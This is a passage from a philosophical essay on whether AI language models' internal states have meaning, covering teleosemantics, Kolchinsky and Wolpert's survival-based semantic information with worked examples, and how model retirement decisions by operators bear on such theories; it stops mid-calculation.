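Shea's example of persistence is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Tumbling takes it away from danger often enough that it survives to tumble again. He limits persistence to organisms, which maintain a boundary, take in energy and continually rebuild themselves. The gas hose does none of these things. He also counts only what has actually kept an organism alive, because almost anything might do so in some circumstances.

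Shea adds design as a separate source of functions. Engineers could build a robot that finds its way to a power source from many starting points and uses the energy to blow itself up. Reaching the power source would be its task even though no history of survival or feedback favoured that behaviour. Shea includes designed tasks because they work in a similar way, but he sets them aside when he explains where meaning first comes from. They depend on a designer's intentions, which already have content.

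Persistence is the most doubtful item on Shea's list. *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions* argues that a process creates a standard of success only if it favours some outcomes over others because of their consequences. Evolution and learning do this. Persistence seems not to. Shea himself observes that when tumbling saves a bacterium, it makes everything the bacterium might do later more likely, not tumbling in particular. A bacterium that survives keeps its useless habits along with its useful ones. If this objection is right, a state doesn't gain a function just by helping a system survive. Even if it is wrong, Shea's definition wouldn't give a language model functions merely because its operator had kept it running for years, since a language model is not an organism.

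### What training retains

A language model has a better claim to functions that come from learning. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next word in a passage. An algorithm measures how far the prediction was from the actual word, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. A later stage, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights again using examples or judgements of good answers.

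The model's operators choose the text, the measure of error and which finished models to keep, but they don't specify that a certain pattern of activity inside the model should stand for rain. If such a pattern exists, it is there because it helped to reduce the error.

Some philosophers conclude that these patterns have functions of their own. *The Vector Grounding Problem* sets two conditions, taken from teleosemantics, for a state to refer to something in the world. The state must have the right causal and informational relations to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying this information. According to the paper, language models can meet both without a camera or a body. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise argues that a state's function can come from learning or design as well as evolution, as long as the state reliably guides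 the system's successful behaviour.

One doubt is whether training counts as selection. *Learning and Selection* (2008) concludes that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not, which is awkward for the view that content always requires selection. Training usually adjusts a single set of weights, whereas natural selection works on a population of rivals. However, Justin Garson proposes counting a process as selection if it retains some things rather than others, even if it doesn't copy them, and Shea's definition requires only learning from feedback. Training plainly involves feedback, so the doubt seems to concern the word "selection" more than the model.

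It is harder to identify the function for which training retains a state. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that language models do not easily meet the condition about selection history. It concludes that after the first stage of training, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in texts and in the labels they give the model's outputs.

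Suppose a hospital camera is trained to recognise feverish faces, and the nurse who labelled the training pictures often mistook children flushed from running for children with a fever. The camera would get the best score by copying her mistake. Training would retain a state that responds to flushed children, because that response matches her labels, whether or not it matches the children's temperatures.

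A score that depends on text does not by itself make a model's states about text. Ancestral frogs were selected for leaving descendants, but nobody thinks that the frog's state is about descendants. Suppose a model's training text includes diaries that record the weather truthfully. A state that correlates with rain on the day of an entry would help the model predict whether the writer mentions an umbrella, so that correlation would be part of the reason training retained the state.

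The two explanations differ when the writers are wrong, because a state that follows what people believe will then predict their sentences better than one that follows the facts. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore seems right about subjects on which many people share a mistake, but less clearly right about other subjects. Its argument does not apply to a network trained to forecast rain by comparing its forecasts with rain gauge readings.

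Others think teleosemantics is unsuited to this question. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects its use in *The Vector Grounding Problem* because he regards grounding as something organisms achieve through encounters with a world that matters to them. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that teleosemantics can explain a state's content only once the system is already using its states, and so can't explain how representation begins. This objection is fair for a network at the start of training, when its weights are usually random and its later parts can do nothing useful with the activity of its earlier parts. It matters less for a trained model, in which some states do guide the output.

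Researchers can directly test how a model uses a state now by changing the activity of part of the network and seeing what else changes, especially in the outputs, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. To find out why training retained the state, they would also need the model's history. Developers can save copies of a model during training, which makes its history easier to study than a frog's evolutionary history.

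### Whose purposes the states serve

Even if training gives a model's states functions, those functions may only be the operators' purposes in another form. The operators decided what counts as an error, as the hospital did for its camera.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) goes further and argues that a system's function doesn't depend on the history of its training. On its account, a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to predict words. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to this overall purpose.

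The paper argues that engineers can give a function to a component they know nothing about. It reports that C. Hurshman argued the opposite about opaque neural networks in 2024. Its example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals helped to provide it, so forming those plates was the minerals' function. In the same way, a state inside a chatbot could have the function of indicating rain because indicating rain helps the chatbot answer questions about the weather, even if no engineer has ever noticed the state.

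This is a convincing reply to Hurshman, and it makes room for error, because a state that fails to make its contribution is malfunctioning. The account also suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at the job people now use it for. But it shows only that a model's states can inherit functions from people, not that they have no others. Suppose a model has a state that tracks a false belief about goldfish that is common on the internet. The state helps the model predict what people write, so it is doing what training retained it for. If an operator then uses the model to answer questions about goldfish, the same state leads to wrong answers and is malfunctioning by the operator's standard. There is no obvious reason why the operator's standard should cancel the one set by training.

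The two standards also differ when the model's use changes. If the operator stops using the model to answer questions and starts using it to write satire about popular beliefs, its deployment function changes immediately, but the model and its training history stay the same. Dennett's coin machine likewise took on a new function in Panama without any change to the machine.

The experimenter chose which movements would earn the macaque juice, yet few people would infer that what the monkey learns is about anything only because of the experimenter. This weakens the objection that people set the standard in both cases, since they also chose the objective for training. But the experimenter relied on the monkey's existing liking for juice, which also nourishes it. A model has no likings or needs before training, so the error measure its operators choose is the only standard it starts with.

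Asking whether training is more like engineering or natural selection may not settle this difference, because Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, doubts that there is a sharp line between the two. Some engineers have brilliant insights, but others adopt whatever solution occurs to them, which may not be the best one. Training is even less like the work of a brilliant engineer, because no person thinks of the solutions.

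A model's operators decide what the model as a whole should succeed at, but generally not what any particular state should track. If a state tracks rain, that is because of the text, the weather and the course of training, and the state would track rain even if nobody ever found it. So the meaning a state gets from training does not depend on anyone interpreting it, though it still depends on a standard of success that reflects somebody else's purpose. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives the makers a larger role. He argues that such models represent a class of appropriate linguistic output that their makers have constructed, rather than directly representing the world through language.

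### A duplicate with no history

If function comes from history, a thing without a history should have no functions. In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that tests this claim. In the version in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, lightning strikes in the Florida Everglades and, by an improbable accident, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson forms. Nobody made the duplicate, and nothing copied it from Davidson. It walks and talks as he would, and his friends find it as witty as him.

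According to teleosemantics, Swampman's brain has no functions when he first appears, so he has no beliefs. Many people find this absurd. The same paper reports an informal survey in which Swampman was the main reason the author's colleagues did not accept teleosemantics. Rosa Cao adds that theories based on history also fit poorly with scientific practice, since neuroscientists freely attribute representations to brains.

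Some of the absurdity is easy to remove. Everyone can agree that Swampman doesn't remember Davidson's childhood and that, if he thinks anything, he is wrong to think he is going home to his wife. Dretske compared him with a car that a storm in a junkyard throws together by chance. The car is just like Dretske's old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we want to call it broken.

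The comparison works better for gauges than for people. If Swampman has the same conscious experiences as Davidson, something may look red to him, and that seems to require a state that is about something. Dretske avoided the problem by denying that Swampman is conscious, but that will not persuade anyone who found the original result absurd.

Millikan and Neander reply instead that they are investigating the real nature of representation, as chemists investigated the real nature of water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but was not H₂O would not be water, even if people took it for water. Likewise, Swampman could seem to have thoughts without having any. This reply is sound if history explains representation in people and animals, but critics dispute this. The reply therefore protects the theory from the Swampman example without giving it much further support.

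Swampman wouldn't lack functions for long. *The Concept of Representation in ML* observes that a duplicate's states can acquire content once it starts to learn from feedback. Shea's definition also allows very recent learning to create functions, sometimes after a single lesson. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory avoids the delay because it defines meaningful information without reference to a system's past.

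A random number generator could, by coincidence, produce exactly the same weights as a trained language model. The result would be a Swampman among language models, unlike an ordinary copy, whose weights come from the original's and so share their history. On a historical theory, the accidental model's states would represent nothing, although it would give the same answers about Lisbon's weather as its trained twin. If an operator then used it to answer questions, its states would immediately have deployment functions, since these don't depend on training. Those functions would all be inherited, whereas the trained twin would have had some functions before anyone used it.

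### The seedless grape

Unlike Swampman, the seedless grape has a history of selection, and that history depends on people. In a wild vine, sweet fruit attracts birds, which scatter the seeds. A seedless variety can't spread this way and survives only because growers plant cuttings. Having no seeds would be a defect in a wild vine, but it is why the cultivated variety has become so common.

In *Seedless Grapes*, Sperber (2007) uses the fruit to question the usual boundary between nature and artefacts. He holds that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artefactual functions at the same time. Seedlessness helps the variety to reproduce, as a biological adaptation does, because it serves a purpose for the people who grow and eat the fruit. A theory of function that recognised only natural selection or only design would leave out part of this explanation.

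A vine has states that track its surroundings. Its buds respond to winter cold and normally stay closed until they have been through enough of it. Opening in a mild spell is a mistake if a frost then kills the shoots. The grower loses the crop, but vines had this response before anyone cultivated them, and the same mistake would have harmed their wild ancestors.

A grower who wants a display in a heated greenhouse might, for many generations, take cuttings only from vines whose buds open when a lamp comes on. The buds would acquire the function of responding to the lamp, and this standard would exist only because of what the grower wanted. But she would not need to know how the buds detect the lamp, and they would still detect it if she forgot why she had bred the vines.

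Both vines depend on people to propagate them, so this kind of dependence can't make a function borrowed. The test is whether a standard existed before people imposed theirs. In this respect a newly trained language model is like the greenhouse vine, except that the vine still has roots and leaves whose functions predate any grower.

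## Meaning as the information a system needs to continue

According to teleosemantics, nothing has meaning for a system without the right history, such as a language model that came into existence by chance. Kolchinsky and Wolpert set history aside and ask what would then happen to a system if it lost some of its correlation with its surroundings. If the loss would change the system's chances of continuing to exist, they count that correlation as meaningful to it.

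### Scrambling a bird's memory

One example is a bird that stores food around a forest and remembers where. To apply the theory, an analyst divides the world into a system (the bird) and an environment (the forest), and picks a length of time τ, such as one year. The analyst also needs to know how probable each combination of bird and forest is at the start. The analyst can picture these probabilities as a large population of birds, each in its own forest with accurate memories of where its food is.

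The analyst then needs a viability function, a number that expresses how far the system still exists at the end of the year. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

V = −H(X_τ) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here X_τ is the bird's state at time τ, and the sum runs over all its possible states at that time. V is highest when a few states share nearly all the probability. The matter in a living bird has to stay in one of relatively few arrangements, vastly fewer than a dead bird can decay into. For the bacterium *E. coli*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of its atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. If entropy is high, the living arrangements can have very little of the probability, so a system has to keep its entropy low to stay alive.

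But low entropy isn't enough. A mouse frozen solid has lower entropy than a live one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this kind of problem, and point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a system could score well without remaining the same thing. They mention an alternative:

V = P(X_τ ∈ A)

A is the viable set, the states in which the system can go on maintaining itself. V is the probability that the system is in one of those states at the end. This version suits the bird better, but somebody has to specify A, which is extremely hard even when the system is a bacterium. It is more practical in engineering, and *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses it there.

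To find out whether the birds' memories matter, imagine moving every bird to a forest picked at random from the population. The birds and the forests are the same as before, but the memories no longer match the food. In the notation of probability, p(x, y) becomes p(x)p(y), and the mutual information between bird and forest falls to zero. The value of information is the difference this makes a year later:

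ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

The displaced birds can't find their stores, so more of them die, and ΔV is large. If we swap rocks between fields instead, hardly any more of them crumble to dust within a year, so ΔV is close to zero.

A hurricane, like the bird, needs a supply of energy. It draws heat from a warm ocean and releases it into the cold air above. But if we swapped hurricanes around the summertime Caribbean, each would still have warm water beneath it and would be in much the same condition an hour later. The hurricane depends on its environment, but not on any match between its own state and its particular location.

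These results depend on the population the analyst starts with. Suppose it contains rock salt boulders in deserts and granite boulders in rainy valleys, so that a boulder's composition correlates with the climate. If we shuffle the boulders among these places, some of the salt will end up in the rain and dissolve, so ΔV will be positive over a long enough time. The boulders would then have semantic information about the climate, although they do nothing with it.

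Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second measure that avoids this result. It covers only information that a system acquires as time passes, which they measure by transfer entropy:

T = I(Y_t; X_t+1 | X_t)

This is how much we can learn about the system's next state from the environment's current state, beyond what we can learn from the system's own current state. For the boulders it is zero, because anyone who knows that a boulder is salt already knows that it is in a desert. For a bacterium that keeps checking which way the food lies, it is positive. But the bird's memory, like the boulder's composition, is already there at the start of the year. If we think only the memory is meaningful, that seems to be because of how the bird acquired it or uses it, and we can't learn either from a correlation alone.

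### The fewest bits that make the same difference

A system can carry far more information than it needs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has to find food in one of two places and carries one bit that specifies which. It also carries 1,000 bits about features of its environment that have no effect on it. Scrambling all 1,001 bits would reduce its viability but wouldn't reveal that only one of them mattered.

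They therefore scramble selectively, by grouping states of the environment together. A rule, φ, assigns each state to a group, and the system's state can then depend on the group but not on which member of it is actual. If φ groups all the hiding places in the same tree, for example, the bird remembers the tree but not the branch. Among all possible rules, they look for one that removes as much correlation as it can while leaving viability exactly as it was:

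S = min I_φ(X₀; Y₀), over every φ for which V_φ = V(actual)

The amount of semantic information, S, is the smallest amount of correlation at the start that gives the same viability at the end. Dividing S by the total correlation gives the system's semantic efficiency, which is 1/1,001 in the example.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert work this out for a simulated agent that lives in a row of five places. One piece of food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent starts in the middle, with exact information about where the food is, and moves towards it. It eats as soon as the food is in the same place or an adjacent one. It dies after five steps without food, and the analysis also covers five steps.

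Since the five places are equally likely, the agent begins with log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits about the food. But if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, it is already within reach, and the agent will eat it whichever way it was about to go. The differences between these places make no difference to its survival, so the three count as one. The agent needs to go the right way only when the food is at one of the ends. This leaves three groups, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2:

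S = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 1.37 bits

The semantic efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

The method blurs the agent's information about the world but doesn't redesign the agent, so 1.37 bits is what this agent needs given how it uses its information, not the minimum needed to survive in that world. A better-designed agent could go left if the food was at the left end, right if it was at the right end, and in a random direction if the food was already within reach. It would never starve during the five steps, but it would carry only 0.4 bits about the food, because its direction depends on the food in only two cases out of five.

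Kolchinsky and Wolpert put the value of the information at about 22.1 bits. This exceeds the 2.32 bits of correlation because it measures the entropy that the agent avoids by staying alive. After full scrambling, the agent heads for a random place. It starves if the food is at one end (two chances in five) and it heads for neither that end nor the place beside it (three chances in five), so it starves 24% of the time. In the model, a dead agent has 100 bits of internal entropy, so these deaths add about 24 bits. This is close to the 22.1 bits from the full model, which also includes the agent's other states. If a dead agent had only 50 bits, the value would fall by about half, but the semantic information would still be 1.37 bits.

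A bit can also be worth far more to a system than the energy needed to acquire it. Acquiring one takes at least k_B T ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is a tiny fraction of a joule. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has time to visit only one of two places, one of which has a hamburger containing a million joules. Without the bit that identifies the right place, the system would get half a million joules less on average.

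### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to a more lifelike case in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. Their simulated forager crosses a plane at constant speed, burning fuel as it moves. It can detect food up to four units away and collects any that comes within one unit. When it detects food, it turns towards it and travels in a straight line until it collects something.

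The researchers then made the sensor unreliable. At noise level η, the forager's direction is wrong by a random angle of up to 180η degrees either way, so η = 0 is a perfect sensor and η = 1 is a useless one. Each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits, so doubling the range of error removes one bit. At each of 200 noise levels, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations in which the forager started with half a tank of fuel, and they used the forager's average lifetime as the viability function.

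Lifetimes hardly changed at first, then fell sharply once the noise passed a critical level. The reason is geometrical. A forager that sets off slightly in the wrong direction will still pass within one unit of food that was four units away, provided the error is no more than about 14.5 degrees. With r as the distance at which it collects food and R as the distance at which it detects it, the critical level is:

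η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R) = (1/π) arcsin(1/4) ≈ 0.08

This corresponds to about 3.6 bits per detection, which Sowinski and colleagues call the semantic threshold. An extra bit lengthens the forager's life most when the sensor is close to this threshold. The threshold stayed the same when they varied the forager's speed or made it wander at random between detections instead of travelling in straight lines.

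In the University of Rochester's *How do living things use meaningful information to survive?* (2023), the lead author compares this to moving a forest bird. If we moved it 100 feet, it would still know enough to survive, but at some distance short of 1,000 miles its chances of survival would drop sharply. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) report in *The Physics of Life* that later work found similar thresholds in Daisy-World, a model of a planet whose living things help regulate its conditions, and in networks of coupled oscillators.

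The forager fits the 2018 definition only approximately. Even below the critical noise level, noise shortens its lifetime slightly, because a forager that is slightly off course has to travel further. When the sensor is accurate, each additional bit cuts this extra distance to about a quarter of what it was, but never to zero. The definition requires viability to stay exactly the same, so if we apply it strictly, every bit counts as semantic, and a perfect sensor provides infinitely many. To arrive at 3.6 bits, somebody has to decide that a slightly shorter lifetime doesn't matter.

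### Who decides what counts as continuing

Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject assigned goals because these come from the scientist, but they acknowledge that the scientist also chooses the viability function. They give three reasons for thinking this choice differs from assigning a goal.

One is that a viability function has to be well defined for every physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, whereas goals vary from case to case. This stops a scientist from inventing a goal, such as reading 37 degrees, to make a thermometer's readings count as meaningful to it. But a standard that applies to everything can still come from outside. Boulders and birds all have mass, so one could define meaningful information as whatever helps a system keep its mass constant. That definition would be just as universal, but nobody would think it captured what matters to a bird.

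Kolchinsky and Wolpert also argue that a system almost always has to exist to achieve anything else, so survival is part of nearly every goal. Exceptions include Shea's robot, which looks for power so that it can blow itself up. More importantly, on this argument, survival is valuable as a means to other goals. If a trader wants only to get rich and has to stay alive to do it, information about her health matters to her because of the money.

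Their remaining reason is that it may be possible to derive the viability function objectively from how the system and its environment behave. They suggest looking at attractors, which are groups of states that a system tends to enter and stay in, and death seems to be one.

In 2018 this was only a possibility. In 2023, Sowinski and colleagues called viability "endogenously defined". By 2025, Bartlett and colleagues were describing the viability function as an emergent property of the agent's own dynamics rather than a utility function imposed from outside. Both groups included Kolchinsky.

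The two positions are compatible if the later one concerns only the value of the viability function. Once a scientist has chosen the probability of being alive in a year as that function, the bird and the forest determine its value. But physics also determines how often a thermometer succeeds once somebody has given it the goal of reading 37 degrees. Viability would differ from an assigned goal in this respect only if the dynamics determined which function to use.

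The later papers do not show this. Bartlett and colleagues write that viability "may be defined" by how well the agent keeps its entropy low or by how well it avoids a death-like attractor, and the frozen mouse could count as viable under one definition but not the other. Sowinski and colleagues describe expected lifetime as "an obvious choice" among several. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) lists further options, including distance from equilibrium and, for some purposes, how little work the agent expends. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely present from information whose use contributes to "a specified function", which again raises the question of who specifies that function.

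Attractors alone probably also can't settle what counts as continuing. A caterpillar changes irreversibly both when it turns into a butterfly and when a bird eats it. To count only the first change as continuing, we need some idea of what the animal is, such as something that feeds and repairs itself. Theories of autonomy try to supply this idea, but they do so by adding to the dynamics a view about which of their features matter.

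The 2018 statement therefore seems more accurate. That doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Different measures of an organism's survival often agree, and Sowinski and colleagues found the same threshold when they replaced the average lifetime with the median or other percentiles. There is much less agreement about what counts as a program continuing, because people can pause it, copy it or restore an earlier version.

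### Meaning without any bearing on survival

A woman who hears that an old friend has had a baby may be delighted, but she will probably live just as long as if she had never heard. Scrambling this information would not change her viability, so it is not semantic information in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense. The same is true of most of what people know about history, music and distant galaxies.

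The forager shows that the problem isn't limited to people. When food is plentiful and the forager is fast enough, the energy from one piece of food lasts until the forager comes across another by chance, so it is practically immortal even if its sensor is useless. In those conditions, a forager with a perfect sensor would still turn towards food whenever it detected some, but the sensor would have no semantic information because the forager would survive without it.

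One reply is to include other goals. Bartlett and colleagues count growth and replication as intrinsic goals of living things, alongside viability. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) goes further and treats the need to stay alive, goals, and value systems all as sources of importance. This would account for the woman's delight, but someone then has to say which goals a system really has. Survival was attractive mainly because it avoided that question.

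A more modest reply is that the theory concerns only the most basic kind of meaning, as Sowinski and colleagues say. This is reasonable, but it means the theory can't show that information doesn't matter to a system. Helping the system survive may be enough for information to matter to it, but information that doesn't help might still matter in some other way. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* reports an argument that only living beings can have intrinsic meanings because only they have an intrinsic need to survive. That argument works only if survival is the only source of importance, and the woman's case suggests that it isn't.

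### From correlation to truth

On a common view, information is semantic only if it has satisfaction conditions. For a factual claim, these are the circumstances in which it is true, and for an instruction, those in which someone has carried it out. In *Thinking about Semantic Information*, Miłkowski (2020) contrasts this view with an older approach that defines a message's meaning by how it changes what the recipient is ready to do. He complains that this definition requires little, since any receiver that can respond at all will receive meaningful messages, and he suggests that Kolchinsky and Wolpert have revived the idea. He considers such an approach incomplete without a theory of what information is about.

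Kolchinsky and Wolpert remove all the correlation that makes no difference to viability, then define the semantic content of a system's state as the probability of each state of the environment, given the system's state. If their food-seeking agent is heading for place 2, the content is that the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, with a probability of one third each. One advantage of using probabilities is that they avoid Dretske's requirement that a state guarantee what it is about. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental* notes that such guarantees are extremely difficult to find in nature.

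But a list of probabilities isn't true or false of a single case. Suppose there are 100 hares in a field: 80 hear nothing, 18 hear the wind rustling the grass, and 2 hear a fox rustling it. All 20 hares that hear a rustle take alarm and run, but only 2 of them are near a fox. If alarm were about whatever usually accompanies it, it would be about the wind, and the 2 hares near a fox would be the ones making a mistake.

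The theory can do better than this. Let viability be a hare's probability of survival, and assume that an unnecessary run lowers it by the same amount whether or not there is wind. We can then distribute the 18 false alarms at random among the 98 hares with no fox nearby, without changing any hare's average chance of survival. This reduces the correlation from about 0.72 bits to 0.05. The remaining correlation is with foxes. An alarmed hare is still five times as likely as the average hare to be near a fox, but it is no longer more likely to be hearing the wind.

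This suggests the rule that a state is about whatever it makes more probable once we have removed the correlations that don't matter. An alarm with no fox present would then be an error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't propose such a rule, so Miłkowski is right that their definition alone doesn't provide conditions for truth, but it may be possible to build the rule from what they provide. The rule still couldn't distinguish "fox" from "dangerous animal" in a field where foxes are the only dangerous animals, and teleosemantics has the same trouble with the frog and the fly. In *Correspondence Is Information*, Miłkowski prefers to start with a correspondence between the thing that carries information and what the information is about.

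### Harm and error

Kolchinsky and Wolpert explain error differently. They hold that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value, meaning that the system would be more likely to survive without it.

Their own simulations include a case that counts against this. They reversed the food-seeking agent so that it moved away from the food. It still starts with exact information about the food, and it still has about 1.37 bits of semantic information, because this measure counts information that affects viability in either direction. But the value of the information is now about −13.7 bits, which means the agent would do better if it had no information about where the food was. It is natural to say that this agent is right about the food but does the wrong thing, as one might say of the mutant bacterium that swims away from its food.

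Suppose that each food-storing bird keeps all its food on one side of the forest, and that overnight a prankster moves each store to the opposite side. In the morning, a bird that remembers leaving its food in the north flies north and finds nothing. Its information has negative value too, since a bird with no memory would look on the right side half the time. Here the bird seems obviously mistaken.

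Yet the birds and the reversed agent have the same relation to their food, since each has a state that correlates perfectly with where the food is and leads it away from there. The rule suggested by the hares doesn't help. A memory of the north now makes it certain that the food is in the south, so the rule would count the bird's memory as a true one about the south. The bird is wrong because it formed the memory by hiding food in the north. Because Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave out the past, and don't require an analyst to separate the parts that sense from the parts that act, they can't distinguish a false memory from a perverse response to a true one.

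## Where the persistence link runs when people decide

A food-storing bird uses its memory to feed itself, but a language model's forecasts help it continue only if people decide to keep it. The persistence link is the causal path by which the information a system carries affects whether the system continues to exist. For the model, this path runs through people's judgements, so to trace it we need to know exactly what they are keeping or ending.

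### What it is that continues

An operator's decision can affect several things that people loosely call "the model":

- A running copy: a program that a computer has loaded and that is answering somebody. An operator may run thousands at once.
- The stored weights: a file from which anyone who has it can start new copies.
- A model in a product: one that customers can use in a particular service.
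- A line of models: a series that shares a family name, in which each model replaces an earlier one.
- The firm that runs all of these.

A withdrawn AI model can be restarted, unlike a dead bird, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model from its chatbot, ChatGPT, in August 2025 when it released GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users protested and the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that newer models had improved in these respects and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

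Even then, GPT-4o remained available in some places. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. It also stayed in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. One version left the API on 17 February, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists another, dated May 2024, for shutdown on 23 October. ChatGPT's voice feature uses a similar base model, but OpenAI counts it as a different model. In March 2026, there were therefore several correct answers to the question of whether GPT-4o still existed. Old conversations passed by default to newer models, so a conversation could continue after the model that began it was gone.

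GPT-5.5 is about to go through a similar separation. OpenAI released it on 23 April 2026 and added it to the API a day later (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). OpenAI plans to remove it from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex on 14 October, less than six months after its release, but developers will still be able to use it through the API (Business Today, *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*).

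When OpenAI says it has "shut down" a model, it means that the model is no longer accessible, which leaves open what happens to the weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires models from service, because the cost of offering them grows roughly in proportion to their number, but it will be able to start them again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi relays the objection that the promise may tie the models' fortunes to Anthropic's.

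Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but paying users of the company's website can still choose the model, and others can request it through the API. Anthropic says it kept the model available because many users loved it and researchers found it interesting to study. It has not promised to do the same for its other models.

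### Who has the information and who survives because of it

This is a problem for a survival-based theory, because whatever has a piece of information may not depend on it to continue existing. Suppose a running copy looks up this afternoon's forecast for Lisbon. The copy ends when the operator's computers finish processing the conversation, whether the forecast was right or wrong. The weights never contain the forecast. If correct forecasts keep anything in existence, it is the model's place in the product, through customers' experience with many copies. Similarly, a worker bee may find a field of flowers and die a few weeks later, while the colony lives through the winter on the honey. We could say that the location of the flowers means something to the colony. We could likewise apply the theory to the whole service, including its copies, but the forecast would still mean very little to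 the copy that looked it up.

The weights do carry other information about the world, such as that Lisbon is in Portugal. But if Anthropic keeps its promise, scrambling that information would not affect whether it stores a retired model's weights, except to the extent that the company's own survival depends on what the model knows. On a survival-based theory, the promise therefore makes the information less meaningful to the retired model. The same was true of the simulated forager when food was so plentiful that it would survive with a useless sensor.

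Setting a date for a model's retirement can have the same effect. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before removing a generally available model from the API, although it may act sooner for safety or compliance reasons. In April 2026 it announced that it would remove the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in October. Barring a scandal or a change of mind, that version would then last until October however well it answered. An analyst who studied only those six months would find almost no semantic information, but one who started a year earlier might find some, because the decision was still open then.

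OpenAI reports that users' comments on GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so one might say that something of the old model continues in its successors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method can't yet handle a system that continues by having all its parts replaced, because it assumes that the division between system and environment stays the same throughout the period analyzed. They leave systems that grow for future work.

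We also can't calculate how much semantic information GPT-4o had in any of these senses, because we don't know what OpenAI would have done if the model had been less well informed. OpenAI's published reasons for its decisions concern warmth, convenience, the number of users and the quality of newer models. A company can replace a model because a better one is available, even if the old one hasn't become any worse.

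### A renewal that depends on one report

It is easier to calculate the semantic information in an invented case. The figures and working in this one come from no published source.

A haulage firm rents an AI system that watches a mountain road through a camera. The firm's manager will use one of its reports to decide whether to renew the contract. On that day, the road is equally likely to be open or closed. The system knows which it is and reports it truthfully, so it has 1 bit of information about the road. If the manager accepts the report, there is a 0.9 chance that she will renew the contract. If she rejects it, the chance is 0.1. What continues is the system's place at this firm, and the viability function is the probability of renewal:

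V = 0.9 × P(accept) + 0.1 × P(reject) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(accept)

Scrambling the information means giving the system's report for one day on another day picked at random, so it is right only half the time. The effect depends on how the manager judges reports.

Suppose she accepts every report without checking. P(accept) is then 1 before and after scrambling, so V is 0.9 either way and the system has no semantic information. The report is true and the firm may rely on it, but this makes no difference to the contract. The system would also have no semantic information if she rejected every report, or if she ignored the reports and tossed a coin.

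Now suppose she waits until her drivers return, and accepts the report only if it was true. True reports always pass this test:

V(actual) = 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9

V(scrambled) = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5

The value of the information is 0.4. The only relevant states of the environment are "open" and "closed", and grouping them together would remove all the information and reduce V to 0.5. The system therefore needs the whole bit about the road, so S = 1 bit.

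The third possibility is that the manager can't check. She has her own opinion about the road, which is right 80% of the time whether the road is open or closed, and she accepts the report if it agrees with her. Since the report is always true, it agrees with her whenever she is right:

V(actual) = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74

A scrambled report would agree with her half the time, so V(scrambled) is again 0.5, and the value of the information is 0.24.

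To find the amount of semantic information, we have to include her opinion in the environment, which then has four possible states. The road is open and she thinks so (probability 0.4), it is closed and she thinks so (0.4), or she is wrong in one of two ways (0.1 each). If we group these states by her opinion alone, the system's report depends only on what she thinks. It still agrees with her 80% of the time, but it is no longer related to whether she is right. She accepts it as often as before, so V is still 0.74.

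Her opinion is equally likely to be "open" or "closed", which makes 1 bit of uncertainty. Once we know the report, the remaining uncertainty is that of an event with a probability of 0.8:

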